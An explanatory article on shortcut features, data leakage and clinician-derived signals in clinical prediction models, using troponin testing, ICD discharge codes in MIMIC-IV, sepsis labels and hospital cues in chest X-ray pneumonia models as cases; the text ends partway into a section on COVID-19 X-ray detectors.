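# Shortcut features and clinician behavior in clinical prediction models

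## How medical records and images capture care as well as illness

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained computer system that estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop one. Its inputs may be a few facts such as age and blood pressure, an X-ray, or thousands of entries from an electronic health record. PREDICT, for example, estimates the five-year survival of women with early breast cancer. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone and note that very few published models are used in routine practice.

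Developers train clinical prediction models on what hospitals recorded, scanned and billed, and much of that data exists only because a doctor or nurse decided to do something. A model can therefore predict well on past patients by picking up how staff tested and treated them, while capturing little about their bodies. This is harmless for some purposes, such as forecasting how many beds the wards will need next week. It is a problem for a doctor who wants a warning about something she has not yet noticed.

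### How developers train and score a model

Training starts with past patients whose outcomes the developers already know. For patient i they have a set of inputs, xᵢ, and an outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. The model, f, turns the inputs into a probability, and the training procedure adjusts f to make the average error over all n patients as small as possible:

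average loss = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here L, the loss, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from what actually happened.

The developers then score the model on patients whom they held out of training, because a score on the training patients overstates the model's performance. Collins and colleagues showed this using data on 20,207 trauma patients. They predicted death in hospital from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. With all the data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.815, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk. When they trained it on small samples and scored it on those same samples, its AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

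This example uses eight invented patients to show what the usual measures mean. The hospital flags anyone with an estimated risk of 40% or more.

| Patient | Estimated risk | Flagged | Had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes |
| B | 60% | yes | no |
| C | 50% | yes | yes |
| D | 40% | yes | no |
| E | 30% | no | yes |
| F | 20% | no | no |
| G | 15% | no | no |
| H | 5% | no | no |

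AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Three patients here had the condition and five did not, which makes 15 pairs. Patient A outscores all five patients without the condition, C outscores four of them, and E outscores three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

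The other measures depend on the cutoff. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here two of four, or 50%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here two of three. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here three of five.

Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes. The eight risks add up to 3.0 expected cases, and three patients had the condition, so the model is well calibrated on average. A proper check needs far more patients and compares estimates with outcomes across the whole range of risk. Halving every estimate would leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the order of the patients would not change, but the model would predict 1.5 cases when three occurred.

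These numbers don't depend on why the model ranks A above H, and testing it on held-out patients does little to reveal the reason. Collins and colleagues object to calling a randomly held-out set "independent", because both sets come from the same source. The same doctors, with the same habits and equipment, cared for the patients in each, so whatever the model has learned about those habits will work just as well in the second set.

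### From the patient to the record and back

A man arrives in an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor suspects a heart attack, so she orders an electrocardiogram and a blood test, gives him aspirin and puts him in a bed with a heart monitor. Each step leaves an entry in the record. The treatment also changes his heart, which changes what she sees an hour later and what she does next. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a cycle in which the patient's physiology shapes the clinician's beliefs, the beliefs lead to actions, and the actions alter the physiology.

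The published first-day charges of one real heart attack patient include two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood), an ultrasound scan of the heart, aspirin, heparin to thin the blood, and a room with heart monitoring. The list contains no measured values, but a medical student could still guess the diagnosis from it.

Images also reflect the decision to order the scan and the way the patient was positioned, and the files carry traces of the machine and its settings along with the anatomy. The outcome a model learns to predict can itself be a clinical decision. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, trained a model to detect obstruction in ultrasound images of infants' kidneys, and they counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation for it. That definition is sensible, but it makes the surgeon's judgment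 part of what the model learns to predict.

Care shapes what gets written down, and the type, timing and frequency of entries depend on how ill the patient is. Statisticians call this "informative presence" and "informative observation". In *Informative Presence and Observation*, a 2020 symposium abstract, Sisk, Lin and colleagues describe it as a possible opportunity, since the extra information could make predictions more accurate.

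Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues sort the entries into two classes. Clinician-initiated data exist because of a clinician's specific action, inaction or insight: prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals, and orders that are not routine for that kind of patient. Routine orders and direct measurements of the body make up the other class, non-clinician-initiated data. The same blood test can belong to either class. If the ward draws blood from every patient each morning, the fact that a patient was tested tells us nothing specific about that patient, but a doctor who orders the test by hand in the middle of the night is probably worried. The predictive information in that second order is a clinician-derived signal because it comes from a suspicion the clinician already had.

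### The troponin test

Troponin tests are a clear example of how records capture both care and illness, because the order and the result are separate entries. One can infer from the order that a clinician thought a heart attack was possible, and the result is a measurement of the patient's blood.

Lee, Noaman and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Determinants, and Clinical Associations of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, followed 1,054 patients who had blood drawn in an Edinburgh emergency department. Clinicians requested troponin for 136 of them. Of those patients, 79.4% had come in with chest pain, compared with 8.3% of the others, and they were far more likely to have a history of heart disease. Their blood pressure and oxygen levels were practically identical to everyone else's, and their pulse was if anything slower. A model could hardly have told the two groups apart from vital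 signs alone, but access to the troponin order would have given it the doctor's reading of the complaint and the history as a single yes or no.

Whether a clinician ordered a test can be predictive by itself. In *Temporal Trends and Clinical Implications of Cardiac Troponin Testing in Emergency Departments*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined 727,772 visits to three South Korean hospitals and recorded how many patients had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart within 30 days. The rate was 0.1% among patients without a troponin test, 0.5% among those with a normal result, 1.3% with a borderline result and 5.2% with an elevated one. Tested patients had a rate of about 1.3% overall. They accounted for a third of the visits and well over four-fifths of the procedures, so a model that used only whether troponin was ordered, with no measurement of the heart, would have an AUROC of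 a little under 0.8 (a rough calculation from rounded rates). The procedure is also a clinician's decision and often follows from the test, which makes the order look more predictive.

Such a model would also give misleading predictions, and its AUROC would not reveal the problem. It would assign every tested patient the same predicted risk, 1.3%. That is more than twice the true rate for patients with a normal result, who make up about 60% of those tested, and a quarter of the true rate for patients with an elevated result. Most results are normal elsewhere too. In *Single vs Serial Measurements of Cardiac Troponin Level* (2021), 17.8% of 37,250 emergency visits with a troponin order and a completed chest pain risk score had a raised first result.

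Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this can affect a doctor's decisions. A doctor orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, then rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still rates the patient as high risk because it relies on the fact that she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find the reason for the high rating, which reflects only her own earlier suspicion. Those extra orders enter the record, which starts to differ from the data the developers used to train the model.

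The opposite error, treating a missing test order as a sign of low risk, is harder to notice. Lee and colleagues measured troponin in leftover blood from the 918 patients whose clinicians had not requested the test. One in eight had an elevated level. Cardiologists judged that only five of the patients with elevated levels were having heart attacks, but 38% of the elevated group died within a year, compared with 2% of those with the lowest levels. Much of that gap reflects age, though troponin still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for it. In ordinary care, none of these patients would have had a troponin value on file, and a model that had learned to associate a missing order with lower risk would have lowered its risk estimates for them.

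How informative a test order is also depends on local custom. Doctors in the United States test for troponin much more freely than doctors in Britain. In an earlier comparison that Lee and colleagues cite, 4.2% of tested patients in the United States had the classic type of heart attack, compared with 14.5% in the United Kingdom, and the PPV of an elevated result was 16.4% compared with 59.7%. Custom also changes over time. In Kim's hospitals, the share of visits with a troponin test rose from 29.8% in 2017 to 45.5% in 2023, while the number of visits hardly changed. Heart disease itself presumably changed little over those six years and differs little between the two countries.

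Test results can be unsafe inputs, as orders can, because a result exists only if somebody ordered the test. The presence of a troponin value, normal or not, marks a patient a doctor was worried about. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, make the same point about physiological measurements in general, since suspicion can prompt those too.

### Why training does not favor physiology

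Training a model to minimize average loss treats measurements and clinicians' decisions alike. If the order for a test reduces the error more than a noisy pulse reading does, training will put weight on the order. Yang and colleagues argue that clinicians' actions are likely to be strong predictors because they reflect what an experienced person saw in the patient's color, breathing or manner, much of which never reaches a structured field in the record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues built models that used only demographics, admission details and first-day charges, and their performance came fairly close to that of models using full records.

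Models may also rely more on simple inputs than on complex ones. Yang and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which neural networks favored simpler features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. Those findings come from particular data and training conditions, and it is uncertain how far they apply to hospital records. The main argument does not depend on them, because training a model only for a small average error does not favor physiology over other predictors.

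### Retrospective, silent and live evaluation

In a retrospective test, developers run the finished model over old records. These tests are fast and inexpensive, and most published AUROCs come from them, but developers can make mistakes when assembling the data. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside a live medical record, gives the example of a study that excludes patients for reasons nobody could have known when the prediction was made.

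The next step is a silent trial, in which the model receives data on current patients as they arrive and researchers store its predictions without showing them to clinicians, so care goes on as before. Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial of their kidney model between August and December 2020. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 on a held-out random fifth of the original images. In the silent trial it was 0.50, and at the chosen cutoff the model flagged every kidney. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more right-sided problems, but giving the model age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The larger cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84, and a retrained version reached 0.92 in a second silent trial. The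 held-out images could not have exposed the fault because they came from the same collection as the training images.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Few of the trials checked the model's output against the actual clinical condition of the patients on site.

A silent trial can miss a model's dependence on clinicians' behavior. The clinicians still examine patients, worry and order tests just as they did in the training data, so a model that depends on their orders will keep receiving them and scoring well. To expose the dependence, researchers have to look separately at the predictions the model made before anyone acted. Yang and colleagues note that a silent trial is a good place to do this, because the model has not yet influenced what the clinicians notice or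 when.

In live use, clinicians see the model's output and may act on it, and its alerts become one cause of the orders and treatments in the record. An evaluation must then test whether patients do better, which AUROC cannot establish. Such studies are rare. HealthDay (2026) reported an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the researchers could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials.

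A good score on past patients therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognize the illness or the response of the people already treating it. It also doesn't show whether the information the model relies on will exist when someone needs the prediction.

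## Shortcuts, leakage and treatment effects told apart

A model can have a high AUROC for several bad reasons, and researchers use overlapping names for them. It is useful to distinguish these reasons because they require different fixes. If a model uses a diagnosis code that hospital staff entered after the patient went home, a developer can remove that input. But removing inputs doesn't help when the outcomes in the training data depended on which patients the doctors had treated.

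### A causal diagram in words

Suppose a model estimates each morning whether a hospital patient with a worsening infection will die during his stay. In a causal diagram of this case, an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it helps cause. The patient's illness has arrows to his measurements (temperature, pulse, blood results) and to the outcome. The illness and the measurements both have arrows to the doctor's judgment, since she examines him as well as reading his chart. Her judgment has arrows to her orders, her notes and his treatment, and the treatment has an arrow to the outcome. The outcome has an arrow to the diagnosis codes, because staff assign them after the stay. The hospital, with its machines and customs, has arrows to the appearance of every entry in the record and to the mix of patients.

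The model makes its estimate at one moment in this sequence. Six terms describe how its score can mislead.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A feature predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably in the setting of intended use, because it is not part of the illness | A marker that only one hospital puts on its X-rays |
| Leakage | The data contain a link between inputs and outcome that will be missing in real use | Scans of one patient appear in both the training and the test set |
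| Temporal leakage | An input did not yet exist, or nobody could yet see it, at the time of prediction | A discharge code in a prediction for the day of admission |
| Clinician-derived signal, available in time | An input exists because a clinician already suspected, tested or treated something | An urgent blood test order from an hour before the prediction |
| Outcome label built from clinician actions | Developers define the outcome by what clinicians did | "Infection" means that a doctor prescribed antibiotics |
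| Treatment that changes the outcome | Care after the time of prediction alters the result that the model learns from | Prompt treatment saves the sickest patients, who then look low-risk |

One input can belong in several rows because "shortcut" describes how a feature behaves in use, while the other terms describe where the information or the outcome came from.

### Shortcuts depend on the intended use

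The usual definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

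Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. In their example of classifying stars and moons, at least three rules succeed on same-source data, based on shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), so no test on such data can distinguish them.

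Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". In medicine, the beholder is whoever decides what the model is for. A troponin order is a sound input for forecasting how busy the cardiac ward will be tonight, but a shortcut in a tool for deciding whom to test.

Data from the same hospital can also expose a shortcut. Records from the same ward a few hours earlier, before clinicians had placed any orders, differ systematically from the full record, so a model could pass tests at five other hospitals and still fail on them.

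### What counts as leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define data leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually inflates a model's score because the relationship is absent from the population the researchers make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that together had found leakage affecting 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers had not looked at the code.

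Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy has eight types of leakage. Four are failures to keep training and test data apart, three concern test data that do not represent the population of interest, and one is the use of an illegitimate input. Their example of the last type is a model that predicted high blood pressure within the next year and used blood pressure drugs as an input. Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) had pointed out this flaw in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, a comment on the original study. A new patient without a diagnosis will not be on the drugs, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who already takes them. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type, because deciding whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem. Their taxonomy therefore does not settle whether a test order or a consultation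 is a legitimate input.

Their use of "temporal leakage" can also confuse clinical readers. They mean that the test set contains data from before the training set, so developers train the model on later data and test it on earlier data. Clinical researchers usually mean a fault within one patient's timeline. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe it as training a model with data for a given time that were not in the hospital's system at that time. A study can have either fault without the other.

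"Leakage" and "shortcut" overlap as well. One pneumonia model learned to recognize hospitals from their X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues cite this as a shortcut, while Kapoor and Narayanan classify the same work as leakage, specifically biased sampling. Both descriptions fit, because the sampling explains how the hospital's identity came to predict pneumonia, and the drop in performance at new hospitals makes relying on it a shortcut.

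Checking the timestamp of every entry catches much temporal leakage, but not all of it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake in building models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Developers cut the records of septic patients at the onset of sepsis but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Time since admission then predicts the label, and so do events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator. Every timestamp is correct, but the developers used who became septic to decide where each record ends.

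### Discharge codes used to predict death

A much clearer case involves the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. Staff can revise these codes during a stay and finalize them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well the codes alone would "predict" death in the same admission.

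The study used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The study split the data by admission date and excluded from the test set anyone with an admission in the training set. Its models used no vital signs, blood results or drugs, but a logistic regression still reached an AUROC of 0.976, a random forest 0.971 and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, 0.973. Published models trained on much more of the record from the same database had done worse.

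The most influential codes explain the scores. Ramadan and colleagues measured each code's weight in the logistic regression as an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same.

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural hemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
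| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

Some of the intervals are so wide that the exact order means little, and a few odd entries further down the list, such as acute sinusitis with an odds ratio of 37, probably reflect rare codes. Even so, palliative care ranked first in the random forest and do-not-resuscitate status in XGBoost. Many of these codes record that the patient was dying or that staff expected it, and brain death is a form of the outcome itself.

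Superficial injury to the cornea, the 17th most important code in the XGBoost model, is harder to explain. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians bother to document this injury when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals low risk. If they are right, the code leaks information from after the prediction and also reflects which problems staff had time to attend to.

One paper describes an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors later diagnose appendicitis, and he goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. A model trained on his final codes would use information about all of these events, even though only the pain would be available to a model running on his first day.

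To see how common the practice was, Ramadan and colleagues screened papers that used MIMIC, in descending order of citations per year, until they had 100 prediction studies. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes from that admission as inputs. MIMIC's documentation warns that these codes are assigned after discharge.

The 40% figure is the share of studies that used the codes. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun those models to measure how much the codes contributed to each score. Leakage also doesn't account for all of the 0.97, since some diagnoses, such as a broken hip or long-standing diabetes, would have been known on the first day. The evidence comes from one hospital's database. The team suspects the problem is worse in private datasets but says it cannot show this.

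*LeakBench* (2026), a set of tests for prediction-time leakage, cites an experiment by Bao and colleagues on predicting death in hospital. The AUPRC, which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.242 with inputs consistent with admission and rose to 0.444 when the leaking inputs were added.

Keeping only the codes flagged "present on admission" doesn't fix the problem, because coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to go by when the record system stored each entry. They would allow codes from earlier admissions if nobody edited them later in a dispute with an insurer.

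### Orders that break no timing rule

A developer can follow all of this advice and still build a model that fails early in an illness. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. When the model runs at 10:00, the order is already in the record, so using it breaks no timing rule. Yang and colleagues point out that the suspicion behind the order may not have existed at 7:00, when a warning would have been worth more. Checking for leakage at 10:00 doesn't measure how well the model would have performed at 7:00.

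They construct an extreme case to show how far apart the two questions can be. With their time units read as hours, it runs as follows. At hour 1 a doctor correctly suspects every patient who will develop a complication, and nobody else, and acts on each suspicion. At hour 2 the model flags exactly those patients, using her action as its only informative input. Say the complications enter the record at hour 14. The model has an AUROC of 1.0 and gives 12 hours' notice of the complication, but its alert comes an hour after the doctor's own suspicion:

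alert to complication (12) = alert to suspicion (−1) + suspicion to complication (13)

Yang and colleagues also prove a more general result. Let Y be the outcome, A the order, B the doctor's judgment, V the other inputs and S the model's output. The mutual information I(Y; A | V) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows V. It is possible to have

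I(Y; A | V) > 0 and I(Y; S | V, B) = 0.

Adding the order improves the model's predictions, but the output contains nothing new for someone who already knows the other inputs and the doctor's judgment. The proof assumes that the order is informative about the outcome only through B and V. Real orders can violate this assumption, for example when they lead to treatment. The result shows that a gain in accuracy can come entirely from the doctor's judgment, but how often this happens is an empirical question. Even then, the score might help a night doctor who has never met the patient, because it conveys a colleague's concern.

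Some papers class this as leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, treats both the blood pressure drugs and the use of antibiotics as an input to the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary score in many US hospitals, as data leakage. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* also lists the start of antibiotics as a leak. In Yang and colleagues' terms, a prescription that is already visible is temporally valid, though it depends on a judgment that someone has already made.

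Much of this disagreement depends on when the tool is meant to be used. If it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, the prescription won't exist yet, so it counts as leakage under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition. If the tool ranks patients already under treatment, the prescription is an ordinary input. A developer who calls the prescription leakage will probably delete it and consider the problem solved, even though the extra measurements prompted by doctors' suspicion would remain in the data.

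Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, reach a similar position on label leakage, which they define as the contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome. They argue that the usual advice, a "no time machine rule", is too simple, and that developers should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions to decide which label leakage is appropriate.

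Timestamps cannot settle questions of cadence, perspective or applicability, taking those words in their plain sense. Cadence is when and how often the model runs. A score updated every hour can use a consultation that happens after admission, but a score calculated only at admission cannot. Perspective is the standpoint from which someone makes the prediction. A nurse at the bedside and a manager planning next week's staffing know different things. Applicability concerns the patients and decisions that the prediction is for. A sepsis score that rises after antibiotics have started may help a manager count cases, but it is of little use to the doctor who prescribed the antibiotics.

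### Outcomes that depend on clinicians

Cleaning up the inputs does not fix the labels. Developers often determine who had the condition from what clinicians did. Kwong's team, for example, counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had an operation. Sepsis labels commonly depend on blood cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed can enter the training data as a patient without sepsis. The model then learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis.

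Yang and colleagues accept such outcomes as legitimate targets, as long as no one treats them as an independent record of when the patient became ill. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that excludes antibiotics to check whether the model still performs well.

Treatment causes a separate problem, which can arise even when the outcome is as definite as death and every input is a physical measurement taken on time. The risk that a model learns from past patients is a mixture:

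observed risk = (share treated × risk among the treated) + (share untreated × risk among the untreated)

In an invented example, two groups of patients have infections, and within each group the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. In the severe group, 40% die without antibiotics and 10% die with them, and doctors treat 90% of the group. The observed risk of death is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. In the mild group, 15% die without antibiotics and 8% die with them, and doctors treat only 10%, so the observed risk is 14.3%. A model trained on these records would predict a slightly higher risk for the mild group, which matches the recorded deaths. But a doctor who withheld antibiotics from a severe patient because of the 13% figure would expose that patient to a 40% risk. Estimating the risk under a specified treatment requires a different method and stronger assumptions than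 predicting the observed risk.

### Four hard cases

A palliative care consultation can be leakage or a shortcut, depending on when the model receives it and what the model is for. If it arrives as a billing code and the model is supposed to run at admission, it is temporal leakage. If the doctor requested the consultation on Tuesday and the model runs on Wednesday, it is a clinician-derived signal available in time. It would then be a reasonable input for planning hospice places, but a shortcut in a tool for spotting patients whose decline nobody has noticed. The consultation can also change the outcome, since a patient may decide against intensive care or may go home to die, in which case the hospital's figures don't include the death.

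Removing the consultation order would not remove the information it carries. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) notes that clinical notes can reflect a decision before anyone formally carries it out. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on the language of critical care notes, describes talk of comfort-focused care as the consequence of a decision, not a prediction of death.

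The white cell count, a blood test doctors use to look for infection, measures the patient's body. But as with troponin, the existence and timing of the test can also be a clinician-derived signal. On a ward that normally draws blood in the morning, a count taken at 3 a.m. probably reflects a doctor's concern. In an intensive care unit that draws blood every six hours, a 3 a.m. count may just be routine.

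The test result can also cause leakage. If the laboratory reports the count at 4:10 but the database files it under 3:00, a model run on old records as of 3:30 will use a count that nobody had seen yet. A model run as of 5:00 can validly use the count, but the data still reflect the doctor's concern. Deleting the hour of the test would fix neither problem, because the patient would still have one more result than neighboring patients.

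When doctors withdraw a ventilator from a patient they do not expect to recover, death often follows soon. A model that runs after the withdrawal and uses it to predict death has no temporal leakage. The fourth and last rows of the definitions table both apply, because the model's input is a clinician's decision that also helps to cause the outcome. "Shortcut" fits less well, because the link would probably hold at other hospitals too. The prediction is accurate but comes too late to inform the decision to withdraw the ventilator.

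The same death raises a different issue for a model that ran two days earlier on blood pressure and oxygen levels alone. Its inputs may not reflect any clinician's judgment, but the death it learns from depended partly on a choice to stop treatment. It may learn for which patients doctors and families choose to stop treatment, as well as which patients could not have survived. Leaving out the last 24 or 48 hours of each stay, a check that *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends for notes, would remove the withdrawal from the later model's inputs but would not change the outcome that either model learns to predict.

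Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, differs from the other cases because it measures the illness. Doctors use it to estimate kidney function, and they diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from that estimate. A model that takes creatinine as an input and predicts whether the patient has kidney disease today mostly repeats the diagnostic rule. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, call this direct leakage. *Label leakage unmasked* reports the same circularity in autism screening, where the models take as inputs the same questionnaire answers that a rule uses to produce the label. This is not temporal leakage, because the inputs are available when the prediction is made, and it is not a shortcut, because the relationship would hold in any hospital that used the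 same rule.

Among the 19 kidney studies that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, average accuracy was 95.48% in those with high leakage and 80.2% in those with none. The studies also used different patients and data, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. When the team added the diagnostic measurements to four models without leakage, accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points, from starting values already above 92%.

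Creatinine becomes a legitimate predictor if the model predicts which people without kidney disease will develop it in two years' time, because today's level is then a measurement of early decline. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, makes the same distinction. It accepts kidney measurements in models that classify current disease but does not count a high score from those models as evidence of early prediction.

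## Scanner, hospital and positioning cues in medical images

An acquisition cue is a trace in a medical image of the place, equipment or method that produced it. The brightness values in a chest X-ray depend on the hospital, the machine and the patient's posture as well as the state of the lungs. Developers therefore can't remove these cues by deleting a column, as they could with a discharge code they distrust in tabular data.

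Some cues are visible marks on the image. Technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style and position of these laterality markers vary between hospitals. Some machines also add printed text. Other cues affect the whole image. Manufacturers process the raw signal differently, which changes contrast and sharpness, and hospitals compress and store the files differently. The kidney model that Kwong's team tested failed when new images arrived as PNG files instead of JPEGs.

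The patient's position also affects how an X-ray looks. Patients who can stand usually face the detector while the beam passes from back to front. When a patient is too ill to leave bed, staff usually use a portable machine and send the beam from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

A cue predicts illness only if sick and healthy patients are imaged differently. They often are, because staff bring a portable machine to patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Traces of that machine in the image therefore reflect a clinician's earlier judgment of how ill the patient was. Developers can also create the link by taking images of sick patients from one collection and images of healthy patients from another. Every systematic difference between the two collections then coincides with the diagnosis.

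### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well neural networks trained at one hospital system perform at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

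| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital models did significantly worse on each other's images than on their own. The model trained on both hospitals' images had an advantage only when the test set mixed the two hospitals, where it scored 0.931. Within each hospital, it ranked patients about as well as a model trained there alone.

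The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients. The labels were also looser there, because the program that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted mentions of possible pneumonia as positive.

With a gap that large, knowing the hospital is nearly enough. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and rank Mount Sinai above the NIH every time. In about 73% of pairs this puts the sick patient first. In about 25% both images come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half. In the remaining 2% the ranking is wrong:

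AUROC ≈ 0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues applied this ranking to the real test set and got 0.861 without using the images. That is higher than either single-hospital model scored on its own hospital's patients.

A network can easily identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal markers were a strong clue, but covering the corners of the images would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

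This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, the team built five artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each dataset had 5% pneumonia overall, and the datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC on Indiana |
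|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on new images from the same two hospitals. Its scores in Indiana fell, but only 39 X-rays there had pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the most unequal Mount Sinai dataset, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one). The evidence that unequal pneumonia rates inflate the internal score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they worsen performance elsewhere. With the hospitals' natural pneumonia rates, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. Its internal score of 0.931 overstated how well it would do there, but its developers had no obvious reason to prefer the other two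 models.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Zech's team trained another network to tell whether a portable Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so knowing the department could help a model predict pneumonia. The team later found that the two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark inverted.

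### COVID-19 detectors with a separate source for each class

In the spring of 2020, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were scarce, and many developers took them from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset used the same approach, combining 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites with the 112,120 images in the NIH collection as negatives.

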